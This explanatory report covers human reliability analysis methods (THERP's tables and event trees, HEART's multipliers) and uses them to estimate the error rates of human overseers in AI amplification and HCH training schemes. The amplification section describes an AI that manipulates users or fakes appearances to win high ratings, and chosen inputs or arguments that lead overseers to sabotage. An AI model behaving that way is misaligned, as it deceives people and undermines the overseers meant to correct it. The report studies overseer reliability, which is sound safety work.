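# Human error probabilities and the failure rate of careful overseers

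## Human error probabilities and the overseers they might describe

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering that studies and predicts how often people fail at defined tasks. Its practitioners estimate probabilities for risk assessments, such as the chance that an operator misreads a gauge, skips a step in a written procedure or turns the wrong valve. The work began with American weapons systems in the 1950s, moved to nuclear power plants around 1970, and has since spread to air traffic control, the oil industry and road vehicles. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) cites a review that found 39 distinct HRA methods, and traces much of what they share to THERP, a method Alan Swain presented in 1962.

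The central quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one opportunity. For skilled actions, Boring puts the usual value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, within a range from 1 in 100,000 to certain failure.

Some proposals for training AI also depend on a person who repeats a defined task. This person, the overseer, answers questions, and an AI learns from the answers. If an overseer is anything like a careful plant operator, the HEPs engineers have collected since the 1960s may give a first idea of how often the overseer gets a question wrong. How similar the two are depends on the kind of failure considered and where the questions come from.

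### What an error probability counts

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines a human error probability (HEP) taken from data as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of times they had the chance to make it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an error and what counts as a chance to make one.

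In an invented example, a technician makes 100 rounds of a plant and logs 20 gauge readings on each, for a total of 2,000 entries. A colleague compares the log with an automatic recording and finds 6 entries that are wrong by more than one scale division. The human error probability is 6/2,000, or 0.003.

Now keep the technician's work exactly as it was and change the definitions:

- If the task is only to read the gauge, and two of the six were correct readings written on the wrong line, the HEP falls to 4/2,000, or 0.002.
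- If the opportunity is a whole round, and the six errors fell in five different rounds, it rises to 5/100, or 0.05.
- If failure means any deviation at all, and another 24 entries were off by less than a division, it is 30/2,000, or 0.015.

These figures all describe the same log, yet the largest is 25 times the smallest. An error rate is therefore close to useless for comparison unless it is quoted with the task, what counted as an opportunity for error, and what counted as a failure. Plant records also often lack the number of opportunities, which is needed to calculate a rate. GRS, the German reactor safety organisation, treats a set of plant records as a usable sample only if the opportunities, errors and working conditions are known accurately enough.

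Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside a tolerance set by the system, and they attach no blame to it. They also distinguish an error from its consequences, so an operator who spills coffee near the control board has made an error even if the coffee lands on the floor. Errors include leaving out a step and doing it wrongly, out of order or too late.

Swain and Guttmann use the term HEP for any estimate of the probability of human error, including an expert's judgement. Where nobody has counted errors on a task, they allow the analyst to use a value from a similar one. They judge similarity by what the person has to do, so two quite different pieces of equipment may share an HEP if operating them calls for the same behaviour. By that rule, an analyst could apply a value for checking a written procedure to an overseer checking a written answer, though the estimate would be less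 reliable the more the two tasks differed.

### How a risk assessment uses the number

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates how a system such as a reactor can fail, how likely each failure is, and what would follow. Analysts break each route to an accident into events that either succeed or fail. They take a pump's failure probability from engineering data and assign a human action an HEP. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, work through a case in which operators must isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The operators fail if they do not restore signal power (HEP 0.01), if they do not restore control power (0.01), or if they leave both of two valves open. The valves have HEPs of 0.01 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.005. Adding the three routes gives 0.025, or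 one failure in 40 attempts. This slightly overstates the total, which is 0.0248 if the three routes are independent. The 0.5 presumably allows for dependence, meaning that somebody who has already missed one valve is much more likely to miss the next.

Analysts use such results mainly to find out where the risk lies. Kelly and Boring describe a screening step in which the analyst sets an HEP to a high value, such as 0.5, and checks whether the action then matters to plant safety. Only the actions that do matter get a detailed estimate. Swain and Guttmann claim only that their values are adequate for judging the relative merits of designs and procedures within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. Deciding whether an overseer is reliable enough requires more than such comparisons, because the answer depends on the absolute size of the HEP.

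### Amplification, HCH and the single consultation

Amplification is a proposal for training AI on tasks that are too large for any one person to do or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a big computer network as examples. In amplification, a person works with copies of the AI being trained. The person receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and gets an answer to it from a copy of the AI. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question. The AI then learns to predict these final answers.

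At the start the AI answers at random, so the person is effectively alone. Before long it can reproduce the person's simplest answers. The person can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, the AI learns the harder answers, and the cycle repeats with still harder questions.

To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers. That model, rather than the person, generates the data from which the AI learns. If the person habitually misreads a certain kind of question, a good imitation will probably misread it too.

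The 2018 experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, so they give no human error rate. The algorithm split up five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. Any error rate for a human overseer has to come from somewhere else, which is the reason for looking at HRA.

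HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised form of the scheme. Its definition is circular, since a person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers as that person would if they had the same machine. The person in effect consults copies of themselves, who may consult further copies. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and get answers back at once. In a stronger version, the people can also talk to one another directly and share a memory. Nobody would build the tree. Zhu warns that the trained AI need not think this way, and Christiano and colleagues expect the tree structure to drop away once it has produced training data. HCH is useful mainly as a thought experiment. If a tree of careful people would give bad answers, an AI that imitates it faithfully will too.

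Each box in the tree is one consultation, in which an overseer receives a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer. Suppose the question is which risks in a hundred-page design document are the most serious. The overseer at the top does not need to read the document. They might ask one copy for the risks in the chapter on power supply, another for those in the chapter on cooling, and a third to compare the two lists. Even in this small job, the overseer could make many mistakes, such as misreading the question, forgetting a chapter, mistaking a subanswer about likelihood for one about damage, or leaving out an item when writing the answer.

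An HEP for the consultation would cover all of these, and it needs the same definitions as the gauge readings did. The opportunity is one consultation. The task is to answer a question of a given kind, using whatever subanswers come back. Failure is harder to define. A plant can set a tolerance for a gauge reading, but Christiano and colleagues have no external measure of a good answer, because the standard is implicit in the way the person combines the subanswers. A workable substitute might be to count an answer as a failure if the same overseer, rested and with more time, would withdraw it. This would catch a misreading but not a mistake that the overseer has come to believe in.

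The failure rate per consultation matters because there are so many consultations. If every overseer asks ten subquestions and the tree goes five levels below the top, it contains 111,111 consultations, and at one failure per thousand, about 111 return a wrong answer. Their effect on the answer at the top depends on how many of them somebody notices and how many made any difference.

### Ordinary errors, breakdowns and chosen inputs

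Every mistake discussed so far has been an ordinary error, meaning a wrong answer from someone who is still trying to do the task. Slips, omissions and misreadings are ordinary errors, as when an overseer takes "no later than March" to mean "no earlier than March". In a breakdown, the input causes the overseer to stop doing even roughly what was wanted. Paul Christiano's example, in *Universality and security amplification*, is a clever argument that convinces the overseer to sabotage the group's work.

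Extra copies of the overseer help with the misread date, since a second copy asked the same question will probably read it correctly. They help much less against the clever argument, which is likely to persuade the second copy too. Christiano therefore treats reliability against chance lapses and security against such inputs as separate problems.

HRA covers breakdowns only slightly. Swain and Guttmann by convention exclude malevolent behaviour from human error. They include the operator who blindly throws switches during a major accident, which they call rare, and the operator who breaks a rule in the sincere belief that another way is better. An overseer persuaded by a bad argument might well fit the second description. The definition could therefore cover at least some breakdowns, but it is hard to see where the data would come from, since operators reading gauges do not ordinarily face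 attempts to persuade them. Swain and Guttmann also call harmful actions that nobody asked for the weak link of the method, because no analyst can anticipate them all and the best available estimate is often a very broad range.

The source of the input matters as much as the type of failure. A random input, such as the next question in the queue about the design document, comes from the ordinary run of work, and nobody has picked it for its effect on the overseer. A chosen input is one that a person or an optimisation process has selected because it makes the overseer fail. Kelly and Boring give their students a harmless example, asking them to read a slide that says "Paris in the the spring", with a line break between the two identical words. A careful proofreader might miss one doubled word in several hundred over a working year and still miss this one at first sight. The students are trying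 to read the slide properly, so a chosen input can cause an ordinary error without causing a breakdown.

This selection can also happen without anyone intending harm. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that is trained to increase the satisfaction users report. Such an AI may maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, because doing so raises its score. The training process tries many messages and reinforces those that earn high ratings, even if they are misleading.

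A bad input is a question or message on which a given overseer fails with high probability, whether or not anyone chose it. For a careful overseer, bad inputs may turn up by chance only very rarely, but selection almost certainly makes them more common. Christiano guesses in *Universality and security amplification* that even a little selection pressure would turn up inputs of the sabotage kind 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does.

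Applying HEPs from control rooms to question-answering trees therefore raises two questions. The first is what failure rate the estimates suggest for a careful overseer, such as the thoughtful AI researcher, briefed on every known pitfall, whom Christiano has in mind. Decades of HRA bear on this question, which concerns ordinary errors on random inputs. The second is whether that rate implies anything about bad inputs. An overseer could answer 999 of every 1,000 questions correctly and still fail every time on one particular message.

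## THERP: error rates from tables and event trees

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest formal HRA method. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) describes it as the most widely used. An analyst divides a job into small actions, looks up an HEP for each one, adjusts the values for the working conditions, and combines them into the probability that the whole job fails. The last step uses ordinary probability theory, but the table values, which Alan Swain and his colleagues produced, are harder to defend.

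### From weapons assembly to the 1983 handbook

Swain worked in the reliability department of Sandia, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. His *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) reports that Sandia had estimated the effect of human error on a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier. L. W. Rook, also at Sandia, later described a way to predict errors in industrial production, and Swain extended it to military tasks in the field.

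Error rates were scarce, so Swain relied partly on a data store from the American Institute for Research, which split each action into sensory input, mental processing and a response. Each feature of the equipment had a probability of not causing an error. For a label, this was 0.9995 for having three to five words, 0.9999 for clear wording, and 0.9994 for letters an eighth of an inch high. These multiply to 0.9988, so a label with all three features would cause about 12 errors in 10,000 readings, not counting errors in processing or response.

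The underlying error rates came from laboratory experiments, and the institute multiplied them by about 0.008 to allow for the difference between the laboratory and the job. An error rate of one in ten in the laboratory became one in 1,250 at work. Swain thought a large reduction was reasonable because psychologists often make tasks hard on purpose, so that a few subjects will produce enough errors to study. But people at work also have to divide their attention among several tasks and are sometimes in danger. The true correction must therefore differ from task to task, and Swain described predicting error rates as an art as well as a science.

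During the 1960s Swain's group gathered its own figures in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. In 1969, as Boring recounts, Swain discussed the use of THERP in nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government assessment of accident risks at commercial reactors, then used the method. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes a planned handbook with Henry Guttmann that would expand the study's treatment of human error. A draft appeared in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the final version in August 1983.

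*Research Information Letter No. 140*, a 1984 memo by Minogue, the research director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists several reviews of the draft. In one exercise, 29 specialists used it to solve plant problems. Another 13 European experts reviewed it formally, and 60 more commented informally. Analysts had also used it in at least 20 American risk assessments. This suggests that specialists found the draft usable. It is weaker evidence that the error rates were right, because presumably few of the reviewers had counts of errors at power plants to compare them with.

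### Where the 1983 numbers came from

Bell and Swain (1983) acknowledge in the handbook's companion volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, that most of the HEPs are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that call for similar behaviour. Minogue warns that some of the extrapolations start from work only marginally related to running a reactor, such as weapons development, the space programme and oil refining. Other values are the best judgement of Swain and Guttmann.

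Bell and Swain therefore tell analysts to replace any handbook value for which they can find better data. They expected realistic simulator exercises to supply such data soon. Much of that data never came, and decades later Swain told Boring that this had been a disappointment and that the tables "were not written in stone".

Unless the handbook states otherwise, the values also assume a fairly comfortable setting:

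- The plant is operating normally, and the operators are under neither too much stress nor too little.
- They are licensed or otherwise qualified, and have at least six months' experience in the post.
- They do not have to wear protective clothing, and the light, noise and temperature are adequate.
- Management controls are about as good as the industry average.

An overseer at a desk could meet most of these conditions or close equivalents, though perhaps not the six months' experience if the questions keep changing.

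### From a task to a nominal HEP

In Bell and Swain's description of THERP, the analyst first visits the plant, reads the written procedures, and talks or walks through the job with the people who do it. The analyst then writes a task analysis, which is a table listing each action and the errors possible at it. In their main example, a small leak of reactor coolant, Bell and Swain analyse the operators in the control room separately from the one who works outside it.

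At this stage, the analyst drops errors that cannot affect the outcome. Swain advised caution, because wrongly dismissing even one error can make the entire analysis misleading. Most of the remaining errors are failures to follow instructions correctly. Bell and Swain only occasionally consider actions outside the procedure, such as an operator turning a switch that the instructions don't mention.

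For each remaining error, the analyst finds the closest match in the handbook's 27 tables and takes its value as the nominal HEP, the probability before any adjustment. The tables cover tasks such as reading and recording displays, responding to alarms, operating valves, recalling spoken instructions, writing procedures and catching other people's mistakes.

Analysts often quote a few entries from the final tables. The nominal HEP for misreading an analogue meter is 0.003. The HEP for skipping a given step in a written procedure of more than ten steps is also 0.003 if the operator ticks off each step, and 0.01 if the operator does not. A checker who uses written material to check somebody's routine work misses an error with probability 0.1. This is by far the highest of these probabilities, although checking may look like the easier job. A checker who expects the work to be correct is less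 likely to notice an error.

Boring and Gertman summarise THERP's error rates for routine, repetitive tasks as 0.003 to 0.01 per operation, and use a musical example to show the risk of applying them to the wrong task. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 requires 3,996 critical keystrokes from the soloist. At those rates, a concert pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance, which is implausibly many for a professional. The rates are too high for the pianist, who has practised one fixed sequence for months. They could be too low for an overseer, who may see each question only once.

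### Adjusting for stress and experience

The analyst next adjusts the nominal HEP for stress, task type and the person's experience. Kelly and Boring give the possible multipliers as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. A meter-reading error with a nominal HEP of 0.003 becomes 0.015 under a multiplier of 5. In THERP, the adjusted value is the basic HEP.

The 1980 draft by Swain and Guttmann distinguishes four levels of stress: very low, optimum, moderately high and extremely high. The optimum is above the lowest level because people who watch for something that rarely happens tend to lose their vigilance. An overseer who answers easy questions all day might well fall into the lowest level.

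The type of task matters because following a list step by step is easier than handling several changing demands at once. In an exercise Kelly and Boring set their students, a valve failure lets high-pressure coolant into a low-pressure system, and the operators must close two valves to stop the loss. A radiation alarm has just sounded, so the students must assume that every action happens under threat stress. The actions still count as step-by-step because one person reads the procedure aloud while another carries it out.

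A scale with three influences and five multipliers is coarse. The handbook discusses many other performance shaping factors, including poor labels, shift schedules and noise, and its tables have separate entries for some of them. The uncertainty bounds have to cover the rest.

### The lognormal spread and the error factor

Each HEP in the tables has an error factor, which describes how far the true value might lie from the tabled one. The analyst divides the HEP by the error factor to get the lower bound and multiplies by it to get the upper bound. A meter reading with an HEP of 0.003 and an error factor of 3 has bounds of 0.001 and 0.009. The checker's HEP of 0.1 has an error factor of 5, so its bounds are 0.02 and 0.5.

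This is based on the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. A value is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than one third of it. THERP uses the tabled HEP as the median. Bell and Swain treat the bounds as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of an action's HEP across all the situations in which it might occur. The HEP for reading a meter would therefore exceed 0.009 in about one situation in twenty.

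The distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. If *m* is the median and *E* the error factor, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln *E* / 1.645

and the mean is *m* × exp(σ²/2). With *m* = 0.003 and *E* = 3, σ is 0.668 and the mean is 0.00375, a quarter more than the median. With an error factor of 10 the mean would be about 2.7 times the median. An analyst who wants to know how many errors to expect in the long run, over many people and plants, needs the mean.

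The formula can make the bounds look more scientific than they are. Bell and Swain say that the bounds rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. The range of 0.001 to 0.009 for reading a meter, for example, was not set by measuring many people's error rates and finding that nine-tenths fell within it. The bounds are meant to cover differences in skill between people and in conditions between plants that the tables do not already allow for.

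### Event trees and recovery

THERP combines HEPs in an event tree. The tree starts at the top and forks at every action, with success to the left and failure to the right. Analysts label successes with lowercase letters and failures with capitals, so if *A* is the probability of failing at the first action, *a* is 1 − *A*. To find the total probability of failure, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure, then adds the results.

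Boring and Gertman use a tree for the same job as the cooling example described earlier, in which operators restore signal power (*A* if they fail), restore control power (*B*) and close at least one of two valves (*C* and *D*). They add a pump that the operators must start (*E*). If the operators forget, a supervisor may start it instead, and *F* is the probability that the supervisor fails as well. There are five ways for the job to fail:

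*A* + *aB* + *abCD* + *abcEF* + *abCdEF*

In the last path, for instance, the operators restore both kinds of power, miss the first valve, close the second, and forget the pump, and the supervisor does not notice.

The supervisor is one source of recovery, which means noticing and correcting an error before it does harm. The diagram shows recovery as a dashed line from the failure back to the success path. An alarm, a later inspection, or anything else in the plant that reveals the error in time can also lead to recovery.

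With the earlier HEPs for *A* to *D*, the first three paths have a total probability of 0.0248. Suppose the operators forget the pump with probability 0.01 and the supervisor misses this with probability 0.1. If the two failures are independent, the chance that nobody starts the pump is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The operators reach the pump step in about 97.5% of cases, so the two pump paths add just under 0.001, and the job fails with probability 0.0258.

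The analyst can now see which errors contribute most to the total risk. Even a perfect supervisor would reduce it by less than 4%, whereas an alarm that reliably caught the failure to restore signal power would reduce it by well over a third. THERP's last steps are to vary the uncertain values, check whether the result changes much, and recommend improvements to the plant.

### Dependence between the worker and the checker

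The figure of 0.001 for the pump assumes that the supervisor is no more likely to miss the step when the operators have missed it. This is doubtful in a real control room, where the supervisor may trust the operators or share their wrong idea of which step comes next. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence, which determine the supervisor's conditional HEP, the HEP to use once the operators have failed. In the table below, *N* is the supervisor's HEP when working independently, and the last column shows the chance that nobody starts the pump.

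| Dependence | Conditional HEP | With *N* = 0.1 | Multiplied by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.00145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.229 | 0.00229 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of certain failure and the independent HEP. Under high dependence, the supervisor in effect repeats the operators' mistake half the time and otherwise makes a fresh check. The chance of repetition falls to one in seven under moderate dependence and one in twenty under low dependence.

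High dependence raises the probability that the pump is not started from 0.001 to 0.0055, or from 10 to 55 failures in 10,000 attempts. It raises the probability that the whole job fails from 0.0258 to 0.0302.

The formulas also limit how much a better checker can help. Under high dependence, a supervisor who would miss only one error in 1,000 when working independently would still miss an error with probability 0.5005, and the chance that the pump is left unstarted would fall only from 0.0055 to 0.0050. When dependence is high, separating the two people's work therefore reduces errors far more than finding a more careful checker. This matters for a question-answering tree, where the checker may be a copy of the person who made the mistake, with the same training and habits.

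*A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) explains the distinctions behind the five levels of dependence. Dependence is direct when the result of one task affects the next, and indirect when both tasks share an influence such as stress. It can also be negative, as when a first mistake sets off an alarm that makes everybody more careful. The formulas in the table cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely.

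Analysts choose the level by judgement, and the difference between low and high changes the pump result almost fourfold. There is also little evidence for the weights of one in twenty, one in seven and one in two. Most HRA methods had adopted these corrections by 2015, but Boring still listed validating them as future work that year, more than thirty years after the final handbook. Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for small actions within one task, but analysts later applied them between whole tasks. Boring says this departs from the original intention, though he does not call it wrong.

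### Diagnosis, old displays and the defenders' replies

The most damaging criticism of THERP concerns diagnosis, deciding what is wrong before acting. Bell and Swain concede that most of the tabled HEPs apply to actions that follow a rule, and that there was relatively little information on mistakes of interpretation or decision. The 1983 edition added models for estimating the chance of a correct diagnosis, but these could not make up for the missing data. Practice has since moved away from using THERP for diagnosis. Boring and Gertman report that the software the Electric Power Research Institute provides to American utilities uses THERP only to estimate errors in carrying out an action, and uses other methods for the thinking that comes first.

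This is a serious gap for an overseer. The tables include tasks fairly similar to reading a subanswer, copying a figure and going through a checklist. But deciding whether three subanswers together justify a conclusion is closer to diagnosis, and it is probably the larger part of the job.

Critics also say that THERP concentrates on omissions, such as a skipped step, and gives too little attention to wrong actions and to the circumstances that lead people into them. Boring describes how such complaints led to later methods. CREAM's developers wanted a fuller account of thinking, and ATHEANA's wanted more attention to context. Boring replies that the handbook discusses thinking, context and wrong actions, and that the newer methods built on those discussions. This is fair to Swain and Guttmann as theorists, but the discussions give little help to an analyst who needs a probability for an unexpected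 wrong action.

THERP's age is also a problem. Swain and Guttmann wrote for control rooms full of meters, chart recorders and indicator lamps. They also did not allow for the emergency procedures that plants introduced after Three Mile Island, which direct operators to respond to symptoms without first identifying the accident. THERP matches tasks by behaviour, so it seems reasonable to treat reading a single number on a screen as much the same task as reading it on a dial. This matching is less convincing when an operator has to find the right page among dozens on a computer display, because that action had no close equivalent on a wall of fixed instruments.

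Kelly and Boring maintain that THERP validates as well as any other technique or better. Tests described later in this report bear on that claim. They also blame some bad results on analysts, who they say often misapply THERP by choosing one value for a whole task without first breaking it down. The tables give HEPs for small actions, so using one value for the whole task leaves out most of the opportunities for error.

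Better data would settle more of these arguments than better theory, but low error rates are hard to measure. At an HEP of 0.001, an experimenter who watched 1,000 attempts would have about a 37% chance of seeing no errors. Julius Persensky, a former head of human factors research at the NRC, told Boring and colleagues that studies would need many more participants, or much longer sessions, to observe errors this rare. He also faulted HRA specialists for never saying clearly which data they needed. In 1984, Minogue recommended that analysts use the handbook with caution, in case they assumed more precision than anyone could yet provide.

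A full THERP analysis is also slow and requires a human factors specialist. In the mid-1980s Swain produced a short form, the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP), for risk analysts without one. According to Boring and Gertman, ASEP replaces THERP's many table entries with a basic HEP of 0.03, assumes that a recovery attempt fails one time in ten, and keeps only the zero, high and complete levels of dependence. With one independent chance of recovery, the probability of an uncorrected error is thus 0.003. Swain deliberately set the values somewhat high so that an analyst who skipped the detailed work would be more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

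## HEART, SPAR-H and other methods that multiply a base rate

THERP is slow because the analyst has to split a job into small actions before looking up any values. In several later methods, the analyst instead chooses one base rate for the whole task, decides which working conditions are worse than they should be, and multiplies the base rate to allow for them. The arithmetic is short, but the choice of base rate can affect the result more than all the later adjustments.

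### HEART and its nine task types

Jerry Williams, of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, proposed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in 1985. *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error to improve operational performance* (Williams, 1988) presents it as a way for engineers to estimate how often people fail and to design systems in which they fail less. Analysts used HEART in several British nuclear risk assessments in the early 1990s, and it has since spread to hospitals, railways and offshore engineering.

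The analyst first finds the closest match among the nine generic tasks listed in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a guide for NASA by Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006). The bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Type | Task | Nominal HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with little idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
| B | Changing or restoring a system's state in one attempt, with no supervision or procedure | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
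| C | Complex, requiring a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, but done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E | Routine, quick and well practised, requiring little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Changing or restoring a system's state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
| G | Completely familiar and frequent, done to the highest standard by an expert with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
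| H | Responding to a system command, with automatic supervision that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |
| Other | Anything that fits none of these descriptions | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

The highest nominal value is 27,500 times the lowest. All the nominal values assume that conditions are otherwise perfect, so the final HEP should normally be higher.

Type G, which covers highly reliable work, has a nominal HEP of 1 in 2,500, but its upper bound of 0.009 is higher than that of type F, where the worker follows a procedure with some checking. This is presumably because researchers have counted so few errors on tasks that people almost never get wrong.

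HEART has no event tree and no separate step for dependence or recovery. The task descriptions are supposed to include both. The description of a type F task already includes "some checking", which covers a supervisor who looks over the work, so an analyst who also reduced the HEP for the supervisor would count the same check twice.

### Error-producing conditions and the formula

The analyst next goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions, HEART's name for harmful performance shaping factors. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition can raise the HEP when it is as bad as it could be. These are most of the larger ones, with a few from the bottom of the list for comparison:

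| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that matters but seldom occurs | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 |
| Signals that are hard to pick out from noise | 10 |
| Information or safety features that are too easy to override | 9 |
| A mismatch between the operator's and the designer's idea of the system | 8 |
| No obvious way to reverse a mistake | 8 |
| Too much information arriving at once | 6 |
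| A need to unlearn an old technique and use an opposite one | 6 |
| Unclear standards of performance | 5 |
| A mistaken idea of the risk | 4 |
| Poor feedback | 4 |
| Inexperience | 3 |
| Too little independent checking | 3 |
| Emotional stress | 1.3 |
| Low morale | 1.2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 |

Conditions are rarely as bad as they could be, so the analyst judges what proportion of the worst case applies, from 0 to 1. If *N* is the nominal HEP, *M* a condition's maximum multiplier and *p* the proportion, then

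HEP = *N* × [(*M*₁ − 1) × *p*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1) × *p*₂ + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. At a proportion of 0 the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. At a proportion of 1 the full multiplier applies.

Suppose an operator copies tank levels from a screen into a shift log. This is routine, well-practised work, so the analyst chooses type E and a nominal HEP of 0.02. The operator is hurrying a little because the shift is about to end. The multiplier for shortage of time is 11, and the analyst judges that a fifth of the worst case applies. The bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and the HEP is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

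Williams attached a remedy to each condition. For delayed feedback, systems should respond within four seconds. For boring work, nobody should spend more than an hour at a stretch on a monitoring task that demands high reliability. For poor checking, there should be an independent check by people with no stake in whether the person being checked succeeds.

### How far the answer moves

A second analyst might watch the same operator and choose type D, because the operator is working quickly and not paying much attention. A third might choose type F, because the log sheet is a kind of procedure and a supervisor signs it. All of these choices are plausible. The analysts could also disagree about how rushed the operator is. The table shows the HEP for each combination.

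| Task type | Proportion 0.1 | Proportion 0.2 | Proportion 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (0.003) | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| E (0.02) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| D (0.09) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The estimates range from 6 failures in 1,000 to more than one in two. Changing the task type accounts for a factor of 30, and changing the proportion for a factor of 3. The type D estimates count hurry twice, because the task description already includes speed, but the formula does not rule this out.

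With several conditions, small disagreements build up. Suppose a technician returns a backup pump to service after a test, following a procedure (type F, 0.003). The plant has recently reversed the order of two steps, the technician is fairly new, time is a little short and morale is poor:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the old order | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
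| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The effects multiply to about 21, which gives an HEP of 0.062. Halving every proportion would lower the HEP to 0.020, and doubling them would raise it to 0.28. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show the technician's inexperience was 0.4 of the worst case rather than 0.2 or 0.8.

The multiplication also treats the conditions as independent. But a new technician may run short of time because of inexperience, and then the two brackets partly describe the same problem. The formula has no upper limit either. A type A task starts at 0.55, so any combined effect above about 1.8 gives a "probability" greater than 1, which the analyst has to replace with 1.

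Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low and its sensitivity as high, mainly because different analysts may match the same job to different generic tasks. They consider this problem especially serious for future space missions, whose tasks nobody has yet described in detail.

### New evidence for the multipliers

Williams did not regard the 1988 values as definitive. According to the account that Chandler and colleagues quote, the nuclear industry at first withheld its endorsement, partly because Williams had not published the underlying data.

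Nearly thirty years later, Williams reviewed the evidence again with Julie Bell of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), they went through some 25,000 papers on the error-producing conditions and kept only experiments with at least ten people in each condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors. That left 180 papers. For each error-producing condition, they looked at where the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using their judgement to deal with outliers.

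They raised six multipliers and left the other 32 alone:

| Condition | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for each 24 hours of lost sleep |
| Unnecessary extra team members | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, in tasks of recall, recognition and detection | 1.02 | 1.16 for each ten years from 25 to 85 |

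Bell and Williams also added two conditions, time of day and distraction. Errors are 2.4 times as likely at the worst time of day, about three in the morning, as at the best, about four in the afternoon. Distraction multiplies the error probability by up to 4, which surprised them because they thought intuitively that a major interruption might raise it by several orders of magnitude.

The evidence behind the changes is uneven. About 15 papers support the new figure for age. The figure for extra team members is based on two older studies and one new one, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was in the car. Bell and Williams also left a multiplier unchanged when they found nothing that challenged it, so an unchanged value has not necessarily been confirmed. For instance, they kept the multiplier of 2.5 for a conflict between short-term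 and long-term objectives while noting that nobody had researched it systematically.

A still larger search on the nine task types covered some 35,000 papers, of which 175 provided usable data. Most of the data agreed with the original values and bounds. The gaps were at very high and very low error probabilities. Unfortunately, this means the low values, which an analyst would want for an exceptionally careful worker, are among the least well supported.

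### NARA and CARA

Bell and Holroyd (2009) point out in *Review of human reliability assessment methods* that some high-hazard industries have developed their own methods. Two of these derive directly from HEART. CARA, the Controller Action Reliability Assessment, is for air traffic control and keeps HEART's calculation method but uses controllers' tasks, such as spotting two aircraft on conflicting courses. NARA, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment, has 14 generic tasks from nuclear plants and takes much of its data from CORE-DATA, a collection of human error records.

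NARA is a useful check on HEART because its developers set many of the same multipliers again from different data. The version that Chandler and colleagues describe, which was still partly under review in 2006, differs from HEART a good deal:

| Condition | HEART, 1988 | NARA, 2006 | HEART, revised 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning an old technique | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 20 | 17 |
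| Shortage of time | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 8 | 3 |
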